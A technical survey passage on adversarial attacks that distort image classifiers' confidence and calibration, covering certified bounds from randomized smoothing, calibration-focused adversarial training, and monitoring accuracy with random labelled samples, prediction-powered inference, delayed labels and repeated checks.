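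Each prediction must go into exactly one bin, and its confidence must lie within both the certified bounds and the bin's limits. The problem is a mixed-integer program because the bin assignments are whole numbers and the confidences are continuous.

They solve it approximately with ADMM, an algorithm that relaxes the whole-number requirement at first and alternates between improving the assignments and the confidences. Its results were up to about 0.2 higher, and so closer to the true maximum, than those of gradient ascent on a smooth version of the ECE.

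The Brier formula is a guarantee under its assumptions, but the approximate worst-case ECE isn't, and Emde and colleagues call it an "approximate certificate". It comes from a search, and a search that stops short of the maximum gives a number that is too low. Adding up the largest possible gap for each prediction and ignoring cancellation easily gives a cruder guarantee.

The optimisation took less than two minutes for 7,000 predictions and 15 bins on one graphics card. Most of the computation went into smoothing, which took about 3,200 of the roughly 5,000 GPU hours that the experiments required.

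*CalCErt* (2026), which addresses medical images, limits how fast confidence can change as the input changes. It combines this limit with the calibration measured on clean data to bound the error in each bin. The paper reports bounds tight enough to be useful across 220 combinations of task, perturbation and network.

### What the certificate excludes among the 1,000 images

With $\sigma = 0.5$ and a budget of 0.25, the confidence-matched attack that lowered accuracy from 90% to 18% is impossible. The attacker can't change any answer at confidence 0.95 or 0.85, and 845 of those 900 answers are right, so accuracy can't fall below 84.5%. But the certificate doesn't protect the 100 images at 0.55. If the attacker made all 55 right answers there wrong at the same confidence, the accuracy estimated from average confidence would still be 90%, which is 5.5 points too high.

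Certified answers are useful even without labels. If an incoming image has a certified radius at least as large as the attacker's budget, the classifier must give its clean version the same answer, although that answer may be wrong.

The certificate protects the ranking much less. Within the same budget, the bounds allow confidence in right answers to fall from 0.95 to 0.87 and from 0.85 to 0.70, while confidence in wrong answers rises from 0.95 to 0.98 and from 0.85 to 0.94. Every wrong answer among the 900 would then have higher confidence than every right one. The AUROC would be 0, and a gate with a threshold of 0.9 would accept only wrong answers. Yet the ECE of these images would be only 0.19, because most confidences would have moved by less than 0.1.

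This worst case would change the confidence histogram. Exchanging confidences exactly would preserve it, but that requires a larger budget. An image at 0.95 can't swap confidences with one at 0.85 until the budget reaches 0.30, or with one at 0.55 until it reaches 0.76. At a budget of 0.8, the certificate still guarantees every answer at 0.95, but it no longer rules out the exchange that moves all 100 errors to the top level. A real network might still not allow such an attack, because the bounds show only what can't be ruled out.

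### Training against attacks on confidence

Emde and colleagues also propose adversarial calibration training, which perturbs a batch of images to increase its Brier score or approximate worst-case ECE, then trains the network to classify the perturbed images correctly. They applied it for ten epochs (passes through the training data) to smoothed CIFAR-10 networks that had already undergone adversarial training. The table compares the best-calibrated networks among those within three points of the highest certified accuracy. Certified accuracy is the share of all images that the network classifies correctly under every attack within the budget. The last four columns give the approximate worst-case ECE.

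| Budget | Certified accuracy | Before | More adversarial training | Brier version | ECE version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 83–86% | 0.109 | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.101 |
| 0.20 | 74–78% | 0.278 | 0.272 | 0.271 | 0.272 |
| 0.50 | 56–59% | 0.493 | 0.427 | 0.413 | 0.422 |
| 1.00 | 35–38% | 0.564 | 0.517 | 0.521 | 0.471 |

Much of the improvement came from further training of any kind. The new objective made a clear difference only at the largest budget, where it gave a worst-case ECE of 0.471, compared with 0.517 for continued ordinary adversarial training. On ImageNet, the gains were only one or two points. Even 0.471 is a weak guarantee, especially as it covers only the certified images.

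#### Defences against maximum miscalibration

*Calibration Attacks* tested a wider range of defences, none of them certified, against the black-box version of the maximum miscalibration attack. The table shows the results for CIFAR-100. The last two rows are for larger networks from a public leaderboard of robust models, and the others are for ResNet-50s.

| Defence | Accuracy | ECE, clean | ECE, attacked |
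|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.1% | 0.052 | 0.606 |
| Temperature scaling | 88.0% | 0.034 | 0.643 |
| Adversarial training | 79.0% | 0.035 | 0.431 |
| Adversarial training on calibration attacks | 84.2% | 0.048 | 0.504 |
| Adversarial Attack Against Attackers | 88.0% | 0.038 | 0.225 |
| Compression scaling | 88.0% | 0.051 | 0.218 |
| Leaderboard model from 2020 | 69.0% | 0.137 | 0.248 |
| Leaderboard model from 2021 | 62.2% | 0.190 | 0.209 |

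Training on the calibration attacks protected the network less than ordinary adversarial training, though it reduced accuracy less. The two most effective defences for the ResNet-50 don't retrain the network. Adversarial Attack Against Attackers alters the output scores to mislead attackers who rely on queries, so it isn't designed to stop someone with full access to the network.

Compression scaling moves low confidences into a narrower, higher range. This works because the classifier is usually right and the attack mostly lowers confidence. But if the new ranges keep the order of the old ones, wrong answers that the attacker has ranked above right ones stay above them. Compression scaling also doesn't help against a confidence-matched attack, and neither does any other recalibration that depends only on the top probability.

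A classifier that assigned a confidence of 1 to every answer would have an ECE of 0.12 at this accuracy, whatever the attacker did. That is lower than any attacked ECE in the table, so a low ECE under attack isn't enough to show that a defence has preserved useful confidences.

#### Inverse adversarial training

Cheng, Modi and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Calibration Enhanced Network by Inverse Adversarial Attack*, train on images that the network classifies correctly but with too little confidence. To create them, they minimise a loss with two terms, one that favours the true label and one, weighted by $\lambda$, that favours a uniform distribution. At the minimum, the probability of the true class is

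$$\frac{1+\lambda/K}{1+\lambda},$$

or 0.25 for ten classes and the paper's choice of $\lambda = 5$. Every other class then has a probability of 0.083, so the answer is still right. Inverse adversarial training adds these images to the training data with their true labels.

On CIFAR-10, this training resisted the underconfidence attack better than any other method tested. CCAT was more vulnerable than ordinary training, as expected of a method that teaches low confidence near every image. Combining inverse and ordinary adversarial training gave about the same accuracy under PGD as ordinary adversarial training alone, and the resulting model stayed well calibrated under the underconfidence attack. Cheng and colleagues don't report accuracy on clean images, so it is unclear whether the combination lowers it.

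When an attacker exchanges confidences between right and wrong answers, inverse training alone makes it harder to lower confidence in the right answers, but it doesn't directly stop the attacker from raising confidence in the wrong ones.

### Does robustness cost information?

One objection to all these methods is that they make confidence hard to move by making it less informative. In the extreme case, a classifier reports the same confidence for every image. No attack can move that confidence, but it has an AUROC of 0.5.

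Adversarial training reduces accuracy on clean inputs. In Stutz and colleagues' experiments, it doubled the error rate on clean CIFAR-10 images. *Ensuring Calibration Robustness in Split Conformal Prediction Under Adversarial Attacks* (2025) cites a proof that the tradeoff between robustness and accuracy limits every algorithm in linear settings. Smoothing involves a similar tradeoff. In Emde and colleagues' tests, a network with $\sigma = 0.12$ had a certified accuracy of 84% at a budget of 0.05 but none at 0.5, while one with $\sigma = 1$ had only 45% at 0.05 but kept 31% at a budget of 1.

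Adversarial training has a less consistent effect on clean calibration. Grabinski and colleagues found that robust networks are less overconfident. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) reproduces this finding with similar networks, whose average ECE was 0.09 with adversarial training and 0.27 without. However, it finds the opposite across a broader set of models.

Underconfidence may explain part of this. Emde and colleagues' adversarially trained ImageNet network had a clean ECE of 0.090, and an attack that raised its confidence reduced this to 0.009 because the network had been underconfident. Temperature scaling could correct this kind of error on clean data, so the error doesn't necessarily mean that information was lost.

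A small problem from Stutz and colleagues shows how the losses can arise. Two points from different classes lie exactly one budget apart, and 70% of the data are at the first point. Adversarial training trains the classifier to give the same confident answer throughout the budget around each point. These targets conflict, so the classifier can do no better than predict the more common class everywhere, which gives an error rate of 30%. CCAT can classify both points correctly because it trains the classifier to be uncertain where the budgets overlap. But its objective leads to confidences of 0.85 and 0.65 when both should be 1, so mean confidence is 0.79 while accuracy is 100%.

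The objection is partly right, but the effect on clean accuracy depends on the method. CCAT had a lower clean error rate than ordinary training on house numbers and a slightly higher one on CIFAR-10. To judge whether confidence is still informative after a defence is applied, engineers would also need the AUROC on clean data, which neither the worst-case Brier score nor the worst-case ECE provides.

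### Guarantees end at the budget

Certified defences offer assurances only within a specified budget, as *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) notes, and the certified budgets are often small. A Euclidean distance of 0.25 on a CIFAR-10 image corresponds to changing each of its 3,072 colour values by little more than one brightness level. An attacker with the usual limit of 8/255 per colour value can move the image by up to

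$$\frac{8}{255}\sqrt{3072} \approx 1.74.$$

This is larger than every budget in the adversarial calibration training table, and larger than the 1.64 needed when $\sigma = 0.5$ to change an answer at confidence 0.95 without changing the confidence. The certificate in the 1,000-image example therefore can't rule out a confidence-matched attack on any of the images at 8/255, the budget of most of the CIFAR-10 attacks described earlier.

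## Checking accuracy with a labelled sample

As a third defence, engineers can ask people to label some of the inputs that the deployed classifier has already processed, then count how often the classifier was right. This check needs no assumption about the perturbation, whereas detectors can miss an attack and a certificate covers only perturbations within its budget.

Each labelled input gives a pair: the classifier's confidence $p$ and whether its answer was correct. If engineers choose the inputs at random, these pairs follow the joint distribution of confidence and correctness on the attacked data. Engineers can therefore use them to estimate $P(\text{correct} \mid p)$, which a confidence histogram doesn't show. The share of correct answers in the random sample is an unbiased estimate of accuracy, whatever the attacker did to the inputs.

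A few labels are enough to detect an attack that greatly lowers accuracy. Suppose an engineer labels ten random images from the 1,000-image example, where accuracy fell from 90% to 18%, and raises an alarm if the classifier got five or fewer right. The alarm would go off 99.6% of the time after the attack and 0.2% of the time without it.

### How many labels it takes

Hoeffding's inequality limits how far a sample average is likely to be from the true average. For accuracy $A$ and an estimate $\hat A$ from $n$ random labels,

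$$P\bigl(|\hat A - A| \ge \varepsilon\bigr) \le 2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}.$$

Setting the right-hand side to 0.05 gives the number of labels needed for 95% certainty:

$$n \ge \frac{\ln 40}{2\varepsilon^2} \approx \frac{1.844}{\varepsilon^2}.$$

Estimating accuracy to within 10 percentage points takes 185 labels, and estimating it to within 5 points takes 738. These numbers don't depend on how many inputs the classifier processes.

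Detecting an attack takes many more labels when it lowers accuracy only slightly. The table assumes that clean accuracy is 90% and that the classifier gets every attacked input wrong. The last column gives the number of labels needed to estimate accuracy to within the size of the fall.

| Share of inputs attacked | Accuracy | Fall in points | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 18% | 72 | 4 |
| 20% | 72% | 18 | 57 |
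| 10% | 81% | 9 | 228 |
| 5% | 85.5% | 4.5 | 911 |
| 1% | 89.1% | 0.9 | about 22,800 |

Hoeffding's bound gives a larger sample size than necessary here because it holds for any accuracy, and sample averages vary less when accuracy is near 90% than near 50%. With the usual normal approximation, about 4,600 labels give a margin of 0.9 points. But a margin as large as the drop in accuracy isn't enough to distinguish 89.1% from 90% reliably. Keeping the rates of false alarms and missed attacks to 5% each takes about 12,500 labels, even if the engineers know the clean accuracy exactly.

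Overall accuracy also can't reveal an attack that leaves it at 90% but moves all the errors to the most confident answers. To detect such an attack, engineers need to measure accuracy among the answers that a confidence gate accepts. In the 1,000-image example, the attack lowers this accuracy from 95% to 87.5% for a gate with a threshold of 0.9. Estimating it to within 7.5 points takes 328 labelled answers that the gate accepted. Since the gate accepts 80% of answers, this requires a random sample of about 410 inputs.

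### Combining a few labels with many predictions

Prediction-powered inference can reduce the number of labels. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, combine a small labelled sample with a model's predictions for a much larger unlabelled one. To estimate accuracy, let $c_i$ be 1 if the classifier's answer to labelled input $x_i$ is right and 0 if it is wrong, and let $g$ be any prediction of $c$. With $n$ labelled inputs $x_i$ and $N$ unlabelled inputs $\tilde x_j$, the estimate is

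$$\hat A_{\text{PP}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} g(\tilde x_j) \;-\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl(g(x_i)-c_i\bigr).$$

If $g$ is the classifier's own confidence, the first term is the average-confidence estimate and the second is the overconfidence measured on the labelled inputs. After the attack in the 1,000-image example, the first term is 0.90 and the second averages 0.72, so their difference averages 0.18, which is the correct accuracy.

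The estimate is unbiased even if the predictions are poor. The labelled and unlabelled inputs come from the same distribution, so $g$ has the same expected value in both sums and cancels out. That leaves the expected value of $c$, which is the accuracy. Engineers only have to choose $g$ without using the sample's labels.

The quality of the predictions affects the width of the confidence interval. For large samples, the 95% interval is

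$$\hat A_{\text{PP}} \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2_{g-c}}{n}+\frac{\sigma^2_g}{N}},$$

where the $\sigma^2$ terms are the variances of $g-c$ and $g$. With labels alone, the expression under the root is $\sigma^2_c/n$. When $N$ is large, predictions therefore help if $g-c$ varies less than $c$.

Angelopoulos and colleagues tested the method on scientific questions, without an attacker. They needed 316 labels instead of 799 to establish a link between protein structure and chemical changes to proteins, and 5,569 instead of 6,653 for a question about health insurance. Treating the predictions as correct gave intervals that missed the true value in every application.

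In the 1,000-image example, using confidence as $g$ reduces the number of labels needed on clean data by 16%, because the variance falls from 0.090 to 0.0755. After a confidence-matched attack, using it as $g$ increases the number by 6%, because confidence no longer tracks correctness.

Engineers can avoid the increase by multiplying $g$ by a weight $\lambda$ in both sums. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) notes that the estimate stays unbiased for any fixed weight and a suitable weight never gives a higher variance than labels alone. A weight of 0 gives the plain average of the labels. According to *No Free Lunch* (2025), the best weight rises with the covariance between predictions and true labels. In the example, the best weight falls from 1 before the attack to 0.2 after it, and the saving falls from 16% to 0.4%. A second model that the attack doesn't fool could be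 a better source of predictions.

### When the sample isn't random

Many organisations get labels only for the answers their confidence gate defers, because people review those anyway. Accuracy on that sample can be much higher than accuracy overall. If an attacker has moved all the errors to the most confident answers, every deferred answer is right, and the reviewers would measure 100% accuracy.

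Choosing inputs unevenly is valid if engineers know each input's chance of selection and correct for it. Li, Zrnic and Candès (2025), in *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference*, study a method that labels uncertain inputs more often and weights each label by $1/\pi$, where $\pi$ is the input's chance of selection. The variance of the estimate contains the term

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{(c-g)^2}{\pi}\right],$$

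so the estimate becomes noisy if large prediction errors occur where $\pi$ is small. An attacker who puts errors among confident answers brings about exactly this.

Suppose engineers in the 1,000-image example label 10% of images on average, choosing each with probability proportional to $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, the best rule for a calibrated classifier. Compared with uniform sampling, this lowers the variance of the estimate by 10% on clean data but raises it by 13% after the attack. The estimate remains unbiased, but the method now needs more labels than uniform sampling to reach the same precision. Li, Zrnic and Candès found a similar problem without an attacker. In a survey of a presidential candidate's approval, choosing whom to ask by a poorly trained model's uncertainty gave less precise results than choosing uniformly.

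Their remedy is to mix the two sampling rules in the proportion that minimises the estimated variance, with an allowance for mistakes in that estimate. If the estimates of the model's errors are good enough, the mixture does at least as well as uniform sampling. An attack could make error estimates from clean data badly wrong, so uniform sampling is the simpler choice when engineers suspect an attack.

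### When the attacker can predict the sample

Labelling a sample doesn't help if the attacker knows in advance which inputs will be labelled. If a hospital always labels the first 738 scans of the month, the attacker can leave those alone and attack the rest, and measured accuracy would stay near 90%. The same happens with a random sample if the attacker obtains the random numbers that determine it.

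An adversary who knows only which past items were sampled can also distort some statistics. *The Adversarial Robustness of Sketching and Streaming Algorithms* (Woodruff and Zhou, 2026) describes an adversary who chooses each new number in a stream after seeing which earlier numbers were sampled. This adversary can ensure that the sampled numbers are always the smallest or largest in the stream, which ruins an estimate of the median. *The Adversarial Robustness of Sampling* (2019) studies the same kind of adversary.

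A labelled sample gives an unbiased estimate of accuracy, even under attack, if the system records each input and the classifier's answer before making a fresh random draw to decide whether to label that input. Even an attacker who knows every earlier draw can't make right answers more likely than wrong ones to enter the sample.

### When the labels don't match what the classifier saw

To measure accuracy correctly, engineers need to label the inputs that the classifier received and compare those labels with the answers it gave at the time. Running the classifier again on stored copies can hide an attack, because compressing or resizing images for storage may have removed part of the perturbation, and the classifier may now answer correctly. A labeller who sees a different version of a document may also assign a label that is wrong for the version the classifier processed.

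If labellers are wrong on 3% of inputs, measured accuracy can differ from true accuracy by up to 3 points, however large the sample is. A 3-point error is more than three times the fall in accuracy caused by attacking 1% of inputs. Labellers who see the classifier's answer first may tend to agree with it. A second model used as a labeller may make the same mistakes as the classifier if the attack also works on it.

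### When labels arrive late

A labelled sample measures the classifier's accuracy when the inputs arrived, but the labels may come much later. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* calls this delay the blind period. For card fraud it often lasts days or weeks, until customers report payments they didn't make. In medicine it can last months or years.

The paper also tested whether monitoring without labels could fill the gap, using about 590,000 online transactions. In one scenario, it relabelled a growing share of fraudulent transactions as legitimate without changing their features. Monitors that used the features and the model's outputs missed this change in all five 30-day windows, though they detected changes to the features in every window. The paper recommends checking against true labels at intervals shorter than the longest period the organisation can tolerate without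 evidence.

Even a good test can fail if the labels arrive too late. *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) simulated a detector that raises an alarm when a mental-health classifier's precision, the share of its positive predictions that are right, falls by more than 5%. The alarm went off soon after the classifier began to deteriorate when labels were instant, but it never went off during the simulation when labels were delayed by a realistic period of months to years.

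Late labels don't necessarily bias the result. *Certified Adaptive Refresh* (2026) proves that its monitoring guarantee still holds if the delays are unrelated to the outcomes and the monitor processes labels in the order they arrive. With fraud, the delays can easily be related to the outcomes, because some victims notice quickly and others never do, so payments with early labels may differ from the rest. Engineers can avoid assuming that the early labels are representative by counting every missing label first as a right answer and then as a wrong one. If 5% of the sample has no labels yet, this widens the range of possible accuracies by 5 points.

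### Checking again and again

Accuracy can fall at any time, so engineers need to repeat the check. If each weekly check has a 5% chance of a false alarm and the checks are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 93%. An anytime-valid bound limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm, however often engineers check.

*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) combines such a bound with prediction-powered inference. Its monitor estimates the average error rate since deployment and calculates a lower bound on it. The monitor raises an alarm when this lower bound exceeds an upper bound on the clean error rate by more than a chosen tolerance.

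A test of the monitor used CIFAR-10 pictures with gradually increasing noise. At each step, the monitor received one labelled picture and 15 unlabelled ones, whose labels a larger network predicted. The true error rate passed the limit at step 600. The monitor raised an alarm at about step 760, and a version using only the labelled pictures raised one at about step 800. A method without labels raised no alarm during the test. These results allow up to a 25% chance of a false alarm, and lowering that chance would delay the alarms.

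Accuracy averaged over the whole period since deployment changes slowly after a sudden attack. Suppose accuracy is 90% for 1,000 steps and then falls to 18%. With a tolerance of 5 points, the true average falls below the limit only after another 75 steps, and the alarm comes later still. Zhang and colleagues designed the monitor for lasting deterioration and cite other methods for sudden changes.

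The system in *Drift-to-Action Controllers* (Lamaakal, Yahyati and colleagues, 2026) labels a uniform random sample drawn only from a recent window of inputs, then calculates an upper bound on the error rate. If the bound is too high, it hands decisions to a fallback such as human review. It labels more inputs when signals calculated without labels suggest drift. A confidence-matched attack might not trigger those signals, so the sample might stay small. The bound would still be valid, but looser.

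*Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) describes GLIDE, a software library that offers similar monitoring for batches, such as a week's inputs. Its guarantee is only approximate for small samples, so each batch needs enough labels of its own.

### Averages, classes and single inputs

A high average can hide a group of inputs on which the classifier nearly always fails. Han and colleagues give an example without an attacker. They set a classifier's threshold on clip art and tested it on photographs, aiming for 90% of its lists of plausible labels to contain the true label. Across all 65 classes, 98.1% of the lists contained it, but in the worst class only 19.2% did.

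Han and colleagues show that labels from the new data make it possible to set a separate threshold for each class, but at a high price. With $K$ classes and a permitted error of $\varepsilon$ in each threshold, the total number of labels grows in proportion to

$$\frac{K\log K}{\varepsilon^2}.$$

No method that fixes the number of labels per class in advance can improve on this rate in the worst case. For 60 classes, the procedure needs at least 74 labels per class, or 4,440 in total, before it can exclude any label from a list with 95% confidence. Its lists were 4.4 times as long as those from a method without this guarantee when it had 79 labels per class, and 2.25 times as long when it had 149.

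Rare classes further increase the number of labels needed, because a random sample contains few of their members. In a test with 345 classes, the procedure needed 91 labels per class. When the most common class was ten times as common as the least common, a random sample of 31,395 inputs, an average of 91 per class, still left 59% of the classes without a usable threshold.

#### Learning where the classifier fails

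In *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift*, Zhou, Fathony and colleagues (2026) try to identify the inputs on which an existing classifier is unreliable. They use one part of a labelled sample of the new data to train an audit model that predicts whether the classifier's answer is right. They use the other part to set the threshold for including a label in each input's list of plausible labels. The lists contain the true label at least 90% of the time on average, even if the audit model is poor. A good audit model makes the lists longer where the classifier tends to fail.

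The test used tissue images for tumour detection, 90% from the hospital that supplied the classifier's training images and 10% from another. With 200 to 2,000 labels, every method reached 90% on average. The standard method fell short on the images where the classifier was least reliable. The audited versions came closer to 90% on those images without making the lists much longer on average.

The guarantee on the average gives little protection against a rare attack. If an attacker alters 1% of inputs so that none of their lists contains the true label, 90% of all lists still contain it as long as 90.9% of the other lists do. The audit model might identify the attacked inputs, but a sample of 1,000 would contain about ten, and the model would learn from only some of them. It also couldn't rely on confidence if the attacker had matched the altered inputs' confidence to that of the others.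 Zhou, Fathony and colleagues didn't test adversarial examples, and they name the quality of the audit model as the method's main limitation when labels are scarce.

#### One answer among many

Even an exact accuracy figure doesn't show whether a particular answer is right. If 300 randomly chosen answers are all correct, engineers can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 1%. That still allows up to about 10,000 errors in a million answers, and the sample doesn't show which ones are wrong.

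Labelling a random sample works better against an attacker who has to act repeatedly. If engineers label a random 1% of inputs and an attacker alters 69 inputs, the sample has about an even chance of including at least one of them. But if the attacker alters one input in a million, a random sample of 738 has a 0.07% chance of including it.
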